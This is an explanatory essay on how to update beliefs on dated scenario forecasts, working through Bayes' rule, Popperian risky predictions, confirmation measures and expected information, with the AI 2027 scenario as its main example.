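# Updating on dated scenario predictions, and when unlikely ones are more informative

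## What is a dated scenario, and what does it mean to update on one?

A dated scenario is a story about the future made up of many specific events, each with a date. People write them about wars, elections and technologies, and readers can check them once the dates pass. One argument is that unlikely scenarios are the most informative, because if someone predicts events that hardly anyone else expected and they happen on schedule, readers should trust that person's general outlook much more than before. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that someone who makes ten really surprising predictions a century ahead and gets one right has done something amazing. The opposing view is that a reader with sensible prior beliefs would have set such a scenario aside at the start, because most things that sound that unlikely never happen.

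Both sides are talking about updating, which means changing how strongly one believes something when new evidence comes in. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, which is easier to follow with a real scenario.

### AI 2027 and its calendar

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on its own website on 3 April 2025. The scenario starts with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches systems better than any human at every task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team. He had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, who was finishing a degree at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it enjoyable to read.

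The story has two chapters for 2025 and three for 2026, then goes month by month from January 2027. In the first chapter, companies advertise agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) that can order a burrito but bungle enough jobs that few people use them. By late 2025 OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one, is building the biggest datacenters in the world. In early 2026 OpenBrain's own AI speeds up the company's algorithmic research by 50%. China begins to nationalise its AI research in the middle of that year, and by the end of it AI is taking some jobs and the stock market has risen 30%. In January 2027 a new model can triple the pace of algorithmic research, and this loop, in which AI helps build better AI faster, drives the rest of the plot. The story finally splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

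Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give numbers behind the scenario's prose in *Footnotes*, a companion page. They predicted that the stumbling agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's Operator had scored 38%, and a typical skilled person gets about 70%. For coding agents in the same months, they predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. These predictions are much easier to check than the claim that agents "struggle to get widespread usage", which people could argue about for years.

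*AI 2027* calls its own task impossible, likening it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but gives two reasons for trying. Painting the whole picture made its authors notice questions and connections they had missed. And by making concrete predictions and urging critics to state their disagreements in public, they "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right." Some of that evaluation has already happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the measurable items at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

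The authors were more confident in their dates through the end of 2026 than in later ones. Up to that point, they were mostly extrapolating straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI-driven research starts to change those trends, and they thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

The authors also thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story. They chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board). Their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, that other team members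 had even later medians, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

### How a forecast differs from fiction and from scenario planning

Many people have called AI 2027 science fiction. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, offers two readings of the scenario, as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI labs, and recommends both. Kokotajlo responded to the criticism in a jasmi.news interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Most fiction, he said, is written to entertain or to prove a point, so its writers have no particular reason to get the future right. His team was trying to guess what would actually happen, and Alexander rewrote their guess afterward.

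Kokotajlo had seen the difference early on, at a writing workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. Some participants wrote about a day in the life of a character in 2035. Others, including him, started from the present and put dates on events. The first kind of story can be insightful about 2035, but no outcome would count against its writer.

AI 2027 wasn't written as advocacy either, though it may well work as advocacy. Its authors wrote that they were not trying to bring about what they described and hoped it wouldn't happen. A sceptical reader doesn't have to take their word for this, because if they shaded the story to alarm people, their dated claims should turn out wrong more often than those of a forecaster who didn't.

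Scenario planning, which firms and governments have practised for decades, can produce documents that look like forecasts. A planning team usually writes several contrasting futures to test whether a strategy would hold up in each, not to predict accurately what will happen. The European think tank CFG, for instance, arranged a set of AI futures along two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In its "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of data limits progress, and by 2027 the frontier has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally.

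That scenario also has dates, so dates alone don't make a story a forecast. The writers have to present it as their best guess. Suppose a planning team writes stories about fast progress, slow progress and a halt, and progress turns out to be fast. One story fits, but one was going to fit whatever happened, so we learn very little about how well the team understands AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues named one course of events as the most likely, so what happened could differ from what they predicted.

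### The rule for updating

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. The prior is the person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. The person gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival hypothesis is true.

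The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, one part for the hypothesis and nine parts against. Bayes' rule, the standard law for revising probabilities, then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader might give 10% credence to the worldview behind a scenario and 90% to a rival worldview. A scenario's worldview is the general account of how things work from which its authors wrote it. Suppose the scenario includes an event due next year, which has a probability of 0.6 if the scenario's worldview is right and 0.2 if the rival is right.

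If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and the reader's credence in the worldview rises from 10% to 25%. If the date passes and the event hasn't happened, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2, because the probability of a miss is 0.4 under the worldview and 0.8 under the rival. The odds fall to 1 to 18, and the credence drops to 1 in 19, a little over 5%.

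In 100 worlds that match such a reader's beliefs, the worldview is right in 10, and the event happens in 6 of those. The rival is right in the other 90, and the event happens in 18 of those. So 24 worlds have a hit, and the worldview is right in 6 of them, which is 25%. The other 76 have a miss, and the worldview is right in 4 of them.

The first number in this example is 0.6 rather than 1, even though the event happens in the scenario. People who hold the worldview can still expect many of their own details to be wrong, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did. The 0.2 for "everything else" is an average over many views, including those of people who expect slow progress, no progress, or the same event for other reasons. Each view is weighted by how much the reader believes it.

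Estimating these two numbers is the hard part in practice. According to the essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, it requires realistically imagining a world in which each hypothesis is true, including the ones a person thinks improbable. Someone who finds an intelligence explosion absurd may have no idea what the run-up to one would look like in 2026, and so can't tell whether that year's news fits. A detailed scenario helps with that, however unlikely it is. Ren and Khoja (2025) published concrete forecasts in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, and Khoja thought these conveyed their worldview better than abstract treatises do.

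### Why the average update is zero

The reader in the example can work out how likely each outcome is before next year arrives. The chance of a hit is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, which leaves 0.76 for a miss. The reader can then average the two possible posteriors, weighted by those chances. A 24% chance of ending at 25% contributes 6 percentage points, and a 76% chance of ending at 1 in 19 contributes 4. The total is 10%, the same as the reader's prior.

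Whatever the numbers, the average of a person's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely that person thinks each outcome is, equals the prior. This is called conservation of expected evidence. The possible updates can still differ in size. In the example, there is a small chance of a 15-point rise and a large chance of a fall of just under 5 points. The reader will probably end next year slightly more sceptical, but the less likely result would move them about three times as far.

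Under this law, a person who would count a hit in favour of a worldview has to count a miss against it, by an amount that the same probabilities fix in advance. A person who feels sure that the news of 2027 will make them take AI 2027's worldview more seriously should raise their credence today. Someone at 10% can't consistently think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever reach 20%, because a 50% chance of being at 20% already contributes 10 percentage points to the average. They can allow at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching 90%.

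Readers can apply the rule to real disagreements. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. A listener who finds the two outlooks equally believable could use 20% and 50% as the probabilities under each. If the event happens before 2029, that listener's credence in Kokotajlo's outlook should rise from 50% to about 71%. If it doesn't, that credence should fall to about 38%.

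These figures are rough, and they probably make the update too small because each forecaster's number already includes some allowance for being wrong about the big picture. The probability of the event *given that Kokotajlo's account of AI progress is correct* is presumably higher than his overall figure, and the probability given Erdil's account is presumably lower than 20%. Using these more widely separated probabilities, the listener would update more on the outcome.

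### Event, scenario and worldview

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the timeline models behind AI 2027 before its release and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than AI 2027 predicted. The scenario felt farfetched to the company's forecasters. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions looked scarily close to reality. This is plainly some kind of update, but it leaves open what has become more believable.

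Updating on a dated scenario can mean changing your confidence in a single event, such as a test score or a datacenter of a given size. It can also mean changing your confidence in the scenario, the complete story with all of its events in order and on time, or in the worldview behind the story. In AI 2027, that worldview is roughly that AI will soon do enough of the work of AI research for it to rapidly surpass human ability. People mix these up when they say a scenario is "coming true" or "was always implausible", but evidence affects each one very differently.

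To see by how much, we can return to the worked example, give the scenario as a whole a made-up prior of 1 in 10,000, and keep everything else the same.

| Credence in | Before the date | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| The whole scenario | 0.01% | about 0.04% | 0% |
| The worldview | 10% | 25% | about 5% |

One miss rules out the literal scenario but only halves credence in the worldview. One hit makes the scenario four times as likely, which still leaves it at about 1 in 2,400. Neither result surprises the people who write these scenarios. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the probability "of literally this scenario happening is extremely small", since every added claim lowers it, but that he expected a lot of broad similarities. In the launch post for *AI 2027*, he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

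Critics are right that AI 2027 as written is almost certain to be false, and its authors agree. It doesn't follow that the worldview behind it is improbable. That needs a separate argument, because the worldview is compatible with an enormous number of different stories, and its probability is spread over all of them. Enthusiasts may make the opposite mistake, treating the later chapters as a timetable after a few of the predicted events happen.

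Some events in a scenario have almost nothing to do with its worldview. AI 2027 has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election. The story needed a president, and Kokotajlo told the same interviewer that the team had picked a best guess and was not arguing for it. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues also name the type of contract through which the Defense Department would pay OpenBrain, and say they chose a specific one for concreteness. If Vance is about as likely to win whether or not AI is about to automate AI research, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and learning the election result should barely change the credence in the worldview.

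An event that happens late can also rule out the literal scenario while supporting the worldview behind it. Suppose the threefold speed-up in algorithmic research that AI 2027 places in January 2027 arrives that September instead. The dated prediction is then wrong, and so is the literal scenario. But a reader who held a rival worldview, on which such a speed-up was unlikely before 2035, should now find the worldview behind AI 2027 considerably more credible, and its sense of pace somewhat less so.

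## When does an unlikely prediction that comes true justify a large change of belief?

The argument that unlikely predictions teach us the most is much older than AI scenarios, and its best-known source is the philosopher Karl Popper. *Science* (Popper, 1957), a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, recalls Vienna in 1919, when students were arguing about Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler saw confirmation wherever they looked. Popper once described to Adler a child's case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately attributed the case to feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as one more.

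Popper objected that no behaviour could have counted against Adler's theory. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save it. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to rescue the child. If a theory fits whatever people do, another case that fits gives us no reason to believe it more.

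Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. Arthur Eddington's expedition found this shift during the eclipse of 1919, when the sky was dark enough to photograph such stars. Popper was impressed by how risky the prediction was. Everyone before Einstein would have expected no shift, and that result would have refuted the theory. He concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, meaning ones that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail.

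Here, a prediction is bold if people thought the event improbable beforehand, and timid if they expected it anyway.

### The Bayesian version

Popper distrusted talk of theories becoming more probable, but his point has a simple counterpart in probability theory. Write P(H) for a person's prior in a hypothesis H, P(E) for their credence that some event E will happen, and P(H|E) for their credence in H once they know that E has happened. There are two ways to work out the probability that H and E are both true, and they must agree:

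P(E) × P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H)

Dividing both sides by P(E) × P(H) gives

P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E)

The left side is the factor by which learning E multiplies the person's credence in H. If H entails E, so that E is bound to happen if H is true, then P(E|H) is 1 and the equation becomes

P(H|E) / P(H) = 1 / P(E)

An event the person thought 50% likely doubles their credence in H, and one they thought 5% likely multiplies it by 20. In *Probability and Surprising Events*, Ballivian quotes the philosopher Paul Horwich making the same point, that a theory gets a lot of credit for predicting something quite unexpected and relatively little for predicting what we expected anyway.

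As mathematics this is beyond dispute, but P(E) is easy to misread. It is the person's overall credence in the event, so it includes the possibility that H is true. When H entails E,

P(E) = P(H) + P(E|not H) × (1 − P(H))

Suppose the prior in H is 10%, and the event E is certain if H is true. If E has a probability of 0.5 when H is false, P(E) is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the credence in H rises from 10% to 18% when E occurs. If E has a probability of only 0.05 when H is false, P(E) is 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, and the credence rises to 69%. The second increase is larger only because E was less probable without H.

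The same equation limits how many times a credence can multiply. P(E) can't be smaller than P(H), because E happens whenever H is true. A credence of 10% can therefore grow at most tenfold, and only a hypothesis that began at 0.1% or lower can become a thousand times more credible. This partly explains the appeal of the idea that far-fetched views gain the most from surprising evidence.

The worldview behind a scenario almost never guarantees a particular event, so P(E|H) stays in the numerator instead of being replaced by 1. For the reader in the earlier example, the multiplier was 0.6 / 0.24 = 2.5.

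### Unlikely on the rival view

An unlikely prediction that comes true justifies a large change of belief only if the event was improbable on rival views and much more probable on the worldview behind the prediction. People often confuse this kind of unlikeliness with two others. They may call a prediction unlikely because the worldview behind it seemed far-fetched from the start, or because it contains too much detail for anyone to expect all of it to be right. Neither of these by itself makes a correct prediction strong evidence for that worldview.

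*AI 2027* makes both bold and timid predictions. Its first chapter predicts clumsy agents, as many people who expected slow progress would also have done. A reader might therefore give that prediction a probability of 0.9 under the scenario's worldview and 0.8 under a rival. If it comes true, a 10% credence in the worldview rises to 11%. The scenario also predicts that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If that has a probability of 0.5 under the worldview and 0.05 under the rival, the same reader's credence goes from 10% to 53% if the prediction comes true, and falls to about 5.5% if it doesn't. These probabilities are invented, but most readers would probably agree that the second prediction is bolder.

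How bold a prediction is depends on which rival hypothesis it is compared with. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, illustrate this with the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan rules out the alternative that all swans are black, but it is very weak evidence against the alternative that fewer than 80% are white. Against a rival figure of 79%, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.79, or about 1.14. The same issue arises with the eclipse. Popper mentions in a footnote that classical physics yields about half of Einstein's effect if one assumes a ballistic theory of light. Any clear shift was therefore strong evidence against the view that light would not bend, but testing Einstein's prediction against the ballistic theory required measuring the size of the shift.

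When someone says that "nobody expected" an event in a scenario, we should ask which views of AI they compared. The event can astonish people who expected no progress but be unsurprising to those who expected fast progress without an intelligence explosion. It is then strong evidence against the first view, but barely helps us decide between the second view and the one behind the scenario.

### A low prior adds no force

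A prediction can also seem unlikely because the worldview behind it does. If the prediction comes true, the worldview's low prior odds don't make the correct prediction stronger evidence for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and making one smaller doesn't make the other larger.

A correct prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9 multiplies a reader's odds on the worldview behind it by 9. For a reader whose prior is 25%, odds of 1 to 3 become 9 to 3, or 75%. For a reader at 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 8.3%. For a reader at 0.01%, odds of 1 to 9,999 become 9 to 9,999, or 0.09%. The first reader now believes the worldview and the third still considers it absurd, although all three received equally strong evidence.

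We can find the prior at which a hit produces the largest gain in percentage points. Call the prior *p* and the likelihood ratio *k*, with *k* greater than 1. The posterior is

*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

and the gain is this minus *p*. For a small prior, raising *p* a little raises the posterior by more than that, so the gain grows. Past some point the posterior rises more slowly than the prior, and the gain shrinks. The turning point comes where the posterior rises exactly as fast as the prior, which means that its derivative equals 1:

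*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)² = 1

Taking square roots gives 1 + (*k* − 1)*p* = √*k*, so

*p* = (√*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1) = 1 / (1 + √*k*)

When *k* = 9, belief rises most from a prior of 1/4, gaining 50 percentage points to reach 3/4. When *k* = 100, it rises most from a prior of 1/11, going from about 9% to 91%. The largest rise always ends as far above 50% as it starts below it. When *k* is only slightly above 1, belief rises most from a prior near 50%.

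The gain also shrinks at the top of the scale. A reader at 90% who sees the same nine-to-one hit moves to 98.8%, a gain of under 9 points. Trafimow (2013), in *The importance of surprising findings in psychology*, complains that many psychology experiments support theories that already seemed likely and so have little room to rise. His example is the theory that six o'clock news shows tend to begin at about six. He is more favorable to surprising findings when the theory was implausible. That is right as long as the theory wasn't too implausible, because a reader at 0.01% has plenty of room to rise but will rise very little after one experiment.

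Several hits can change this. If a reader starts at 0.01% and sees five independent nine-to-one hits, their credence rises to 0.09%, 0.8%, 6.8%, 40% and then 86%. The fifth hit raises it by 46 percentage points and the first by less than a tenth of a point, although the two are equally strong evidence. The reader follows the same rule throughout, even though an observer might think they ignored the early hits and overreacted to the later ones.

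In a similar dispute about miracles, David Hume and his followers put most of the weight on how improbable a miracle is to begin with. Lydia McGrew replied in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* that the weight of the testimony depends on how much more probable the testimony would be if the event had happened than if it hadn't, and not on the event's prior probability. In her simplest example, evidence with a ratio of 10 to 1 raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 to about 0.5. A sceptic can still say that the evidence wasn't enough, but not that the low prior made it weak.

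Far-fetched outlooks seem to gain a lot of support from being right, probably because they produce more predictions that other people think improbable. When their predictions are ones other people also expect, the effect disappears. For example, astrology is a very improbable theory, but it gains no support when an astrologer correctly predicts rain in Bergen in November, because rain is common there at that time of year.

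### Unlikely because it is detailed

Any exact sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Most sequences would surprise no one, but 100 tails in a row would make people check whether the coin was fair, even though a fair coin is just as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

Horwich's account of surprise, as Ballivian sets it out, explains the difference. For an event E to be surprising, "it is not sufficient that E's probability be small." We must also have been assuming some circumstances C that made E improbable, and E must make C much less credible. Here C is the assumption that the coin is fair. Suppose our prior probability that the coin had two tails was one in a billion. A hundred tails are 10³⁰ times more probable with a two-tailed coin than with a fair one, so after seeing them we should be almost certain that the coin has two tails. For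 a jumbled sequence, there is no similar alternative to a fair coin. Someone might have rigged the tosses to produce that jumble, but they could equally have picked any other, so rigging makes this one no more probable than chance does.

The same is true of lotteries, where the numbers are smaller. McGrew observes that we have more reason to suspect cheating if one person wins three 100-ticket lotteries than if they win a single lottery with a million tickets, although each has a one-in-a-million chance of happening by luck. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone rigged the result for one of the players, each equally likely to be the one favoured. In the big lottery, the chance that a fixer would favour this particular winner is one in a million, the same as by luck, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and our suspicion doesn't change. In the small lotteries, if the same hundred people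 play each time and a fixer rigs all three for one player, the chance that they would favour this winner is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the probability by luck. The odds on cheating rise from about 1 to 1,000 to about 10 to 1.

Detail matters in the same way when somebody reports an event. McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness loses no credibility by reporting something whose prior is low only because it is specific, such as the result of a fair lottery. For example, a newspaper that prints the right winning number 99% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong one, might report that 482,913 has won out of a million possible numbers. The probability of this report is 0.99 if that number won, but only about one in a hundred million if it didn't, because the newspaper would have to make a mistake and happen to print 482,913. The likelihood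 ratio of about 99 million outweighs the prior odds of one to a million, so we can be 99% sure that the report is right, and we have no reason to trust the newspaper less than before.

Some unlikely stories do make the teller less credible. McGrew analyses the case of Henry, a character invented by the philosopher Robert Fogelin, who tells dinner guests about one chance meeting with a celebrity after another. Suppose each meeting has a prior probability of 1%, and so does the hypothesis that Henry is an extravagant liar. After one story, it is slightly more likely than not that the meeting happened, and also that Henry is a liar. Both can be likely because liars sometimes do meet celebrities. After a second story, the probability of each meeting falls to about 2%, and the probability that Henry is a liar rises to 99%. A liar has a motive to make up such stories, whereas a careless newspaper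 has no reason to choose 482,913. Henry's lying would also explain every story, while his honesty would require a new coincidence each time.

For a scenario, this means that improbable details neither strengthen a hit nor discredit the author, provided that they are equally improbable on every view. Suppose that a scenario predicts a giant datacenter next year, with a probability of 0.6 under its worldview and 0.2 under the rival, and also names the US state in which it will stand. If the worldview has no bearing on the choice among fifty states, the probabilities fall to 0.012 and 0.004. The reader's overall credence in the prediction has dropped from 24% to about half a percent. If it comes true, though, the ratio is still 3, and their credence in the worldview still goes from 10% to 25%. (The detail does make the full story less likely to come true, by the conjunction rule.)

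The reader may still be right to take notice, because the correct detail is strong evidence that the authors had a source inside the company. With a source they would have known the state, while without one they had a 1 in 50 chance of guessing it. A reader who concludes that they had a source might reasonably trust their next claim about that company more. The detail is still very weak evidence about whether AI will soon automate AI research.

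Part of the surprise can also come from assumptions that the worldview doesn't supply. Trafimow calls these auxiliary assumptions, and argues that most surprising results in psychology are surprising only because nobody expected the method to work. In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. That depends on fast AI progress, which the worldview is about, and on how Chinese leaders would respond to it. Suppose that fast progress has a probability of 0.8 under the worldview and 0.4 under a rival. Suppose also that, under either view, the leaders would start nationalising one time in ten if progress were fast, and never otherwise. The event then has a probability of 0.08 under the worldview and 0.04 under the rival. It would be surprising under both, but it would favour the worldview by a ratio of only 2. A reader would learn more from it about Chinese politics than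 about the worldview.

A correct detail can be strong evidence for a theory that gave a reason to expect it. Van Dongen and colleagues retell an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a thirty-day month there are 4,060 ways to choose three days. If a meteorological method gives those three dates a probability of one half, a hit is about 2,000 times more probable under that method than it would be for someone who knew only that it would rain on three days.

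They also work through an invented clinical trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress, psychotherapy alone and psychotherapy with regulated doses of MDMA. A vague hypothesis predicts a success rate below 50% for psychotherapy alone and above 50% with MDMA. A specific hypothesis predicts 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model on which any pair of rates is equally likely. Suppose that a quarter of the patients recover with psychotherapy alone and three quarters with MDMA. With 20 patients in each group, the evidence favours the specific hypothesis over that model by 16.5 to 1, and the vague one by only 3.9 to 1. Even with four patients in each group, it favours the specific hypothesis by 4.4 to 1, which is more than the vague one achieves with 20.

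Support for the vague hypothesis had almost reached its limit. That hypothesis allows a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so no amount of data could favour it over the open-ended model by more than 4 to 1. The specific hypothesis allows a hundredth of them, so data could favour it by up to 100 to 1. But its support also falls quickly if the recovery rates are outside its narrow ranges, while the vague hypothesis tolerates much more error. Here, unlike in the datacenter example, adding detail makes a correct prediction stronger evidence, because it also makes the prediction easier to prove wrong.

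### What counts as a larger change

Whether unlikely scenarios are the most informative also depends on how one measures a change of belief. In the table, three readers see the same nine-to-one hit. The last column uses a less familiar measure, the fall in improbability, where improbability means 1 divided by the credence.

| Prior | Posterior | Gain in percentage points | Credence multiplied by | Likelihood ratio | Fall in improbability |
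|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 50 | 3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 | 8.3 | 9 | 88 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.08 | 9.0 | 9 | 8,888 |

The reader at 25% has learned by far the most in percentage points, but the reader at 0.01% has learned the most if we measure by the factor by which credence grew or by the fall in improbability. By the likelihood ratio, they have all learned the same amount. Philosophers call these confirmation measures, and Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, showed that many arguments about evidence tacitly depend on which measure is used. The argument for unlikely scenarios does too, if its supporters go from "my credence has grown ninefold" to "my view of the world has changed a lot".

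Roberto Festa made this question more precise by asking whether, when two hypotheses predict some evidence equally well, the initially more probable one or the less probable one gains more from it. He named the possible answers "Matthew properties", after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche 2014) sets out six of them, three for evidence that supports a hypothesis and three for evidence against it. Under a Matthew effect the more probable hypothesis gains more, under a reverse Matthew effect it gains less, and under Matthew independence the initial probabilities make no difference.

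"Equally successful" here means that P(E|H) / P(E), the multiplier from the Bayesian version, is the same for both hypotheses. Suppose it is 3, so that one hypothesis goes from 20% to 60% and another from 0.1% to 0.3%. The multiplicative gains are equal by assumption, but in percentage points there is a Matthew effect: the more probable hypothesis gains 40 points and the other gains 0.2. The likelihood ratio is also higher for the more probable hypothesis, at 6 against about 3, because tripling a credence of 20% takes stronger evidence than tripling one of 0.1%. This doesn't conflict with the table, which held the likelihood ratio constant instead. Roche corrected Festa's classification for evidence that refutes a hypothesis outright, but the correction doesn't affect these results for favourable evidence.

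The fall in improbability does show a reverse Matthew effect. In the example, the improbable hypothesis scores 667 and the probable one 3.3. Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, defend it as a legitimate measure and say the effect has a "distinctive Popperian flavor", since it favours improbable hypotheses that would be informative if true. Roche (2018), in *Is there a place in Bayesian confirmation theory for the Reverse Matthew Effect?*, is doubtful, because all the standard measures run counter to the effect, and so do the five ways of understanding evidential support that he examines, including one built on Popper's own idea of corroboration.

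Roche seems right about this, at least for someone deciding what to believe. A measure that makes a move from 0.1% to 0.3% two hundred times larger than a move from 20% to 60% may capture something about scientific ambition, but it's a strange guide to changing one's mind. The likelihood ratio is better for judging how strong a piece of evidence is, because two people with very different priors can agree on it. Percentage points are closer to what matters when deciding whether to act differently, since the expected harm from a disaster rises with its probability. Even a small increase in points can be worth acting on if the disaster is bad enough.

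### Informative if it happens, or informative on average

In the cases discussed so far, the predicted event happened. Before the date arrives, a reader choosing which predictions to watch also has to consider how likely each one is to come true. A very bold prediction may be almost certain to fail whichever view is right.

Information theory gives a way to compare such tests. For each outcome, the amount that a reader learns, in bits, is

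posterior × log₂(posterior / prior) + (1 − posterior) × log₂((1 − posterior) / (1 − prior))

A person who goes from 50% to certainty learns one bit. The formula gives zero if the credence doesn't change and a positive number if it rises or falls. The expected information of the test is the average of the bits from each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability.

Take the familiar reader at 10%, and an event with a probability of 0.6 under the worldview and 0.2 under the rival. A hit brings the credence to 25%, so the reader learns

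0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.10) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.90) = 0.330 − 0.197 = 0.133 bits

A miss brings it to about 5.3%, and the same sum gives 0.021 bits. The probability of a hit is 0.24, so the expected information is

0.24 × 0.133 + 0.76 × 0.021 = 0.048 bits

Now take a much bolder prediction, with a probability of 0.02 under the worldview and 0.001 under the rival. A hit has a likelihood ratio of 20, lifts the reader from 10% to 69%, and carries 1.44 bits. But its overall probability is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029. A miss moves the reader from 10% to 9.8% and carries almost nothing, about 0.00002 bits. The expected information is

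0.0029 × 1.44 + 0.9971 × 0.00002 = 0.004 bits

A hit on the bold prediction is about eleven times as informative as a hit on the ordinary one, but it happens about one-eightieth as often. On average, this reader learns about eleven times more from the ordinary prediction. For scale, learning for certain which view is right would give the reader 0.47 bits of information on average.

A forecaster who makes only predictions like the second one risks little. Unlike the soothsayers Popper complained of, who speak so vaguely that they can hardly be wrong, this forecaster is wrong nearly every time. But even people who share the worldview expected the misses, so each one lowers confidence in the worldview by only a fifth of a percentage point, while a single success would establish the forecaster's reputation.

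The remedy is to find events that are probable on one view and improbable on the other. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.03, a hit again has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the reader's credence to 69%. But the chance of a hit is now 8.7%, and a miss lowers the credence to 4.4%.

| Probability under the worldview and the rival | Chance of a hit | Credence after a hit | Credence after a miss | Expected information |
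|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 24% | 25% | 5.3% | 0.048 bits |
| 0.02 and 0.001 | 0.29% | 69% | 9.8% | 0.004 bits |
| 0.6 and 0.03 | 8.7% | 69% | 4.4% | 0.154 bits |

A prediction is discriminating if a worldview and its rival give it clearly different probabilities. The second row shows that the difference between the probabilities matters as well as their ratio. Einstein's prediction was discriminating in both respects, because Eddington should have found the shift if the theory was right and probably shouldn't have if it was wrong.

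This also resolves part of a long-standing disagreement between Popper's followers and Bayesians. Many Bayesians say that once the result is in, the test's severity doesn't matter, because the likelihoods contain everything relevant. Van Dongen and colleagues agree, but argue that severity matters earlier, when people choose which hypotheses to compare and what to observe. They measure a test's value by the average absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, which ranks the three tests above in the same order as expected information does. In *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, Poletiek (2009) points out that Popper himself proposed a probabilistic measure of severity in 1963, and finds striking similarities between it and later models based on information gain.

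Applying this to a scenario takes care, because its authors may not expect its boldest events at the stated times. *AI 2027* has a threefold research speed-up arriving in January 2027. A rival forecaster who expects nothing like that for a decade would give it a tiny probability, so a hit would be very strong evidence against the rival's view. But the authors' own medians were later than the story's dates, so even someone who fully shares their worldview should expect a miss that month, and should lose little confidence in that worldview if the speed-up doesn't arrive then.

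## What does a date add to a prediction?

An undated prediction can't fail, because there is always more time for it to come true. In November 2010, a group of economists and commentators including John Taylor and Niall Ferguson wrote an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, warning that the Fed's planned asset purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". More than seven years later, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quoted the letter and complained that none of the signers had admitted a mistake. But the quoted warning names no year, so a signer could always reply that the inflation was still coming. It also mentions only a risk, which could have been real even if neither outcome occurred.

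Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been. The first obstacle was that many were too imprecise to judge.

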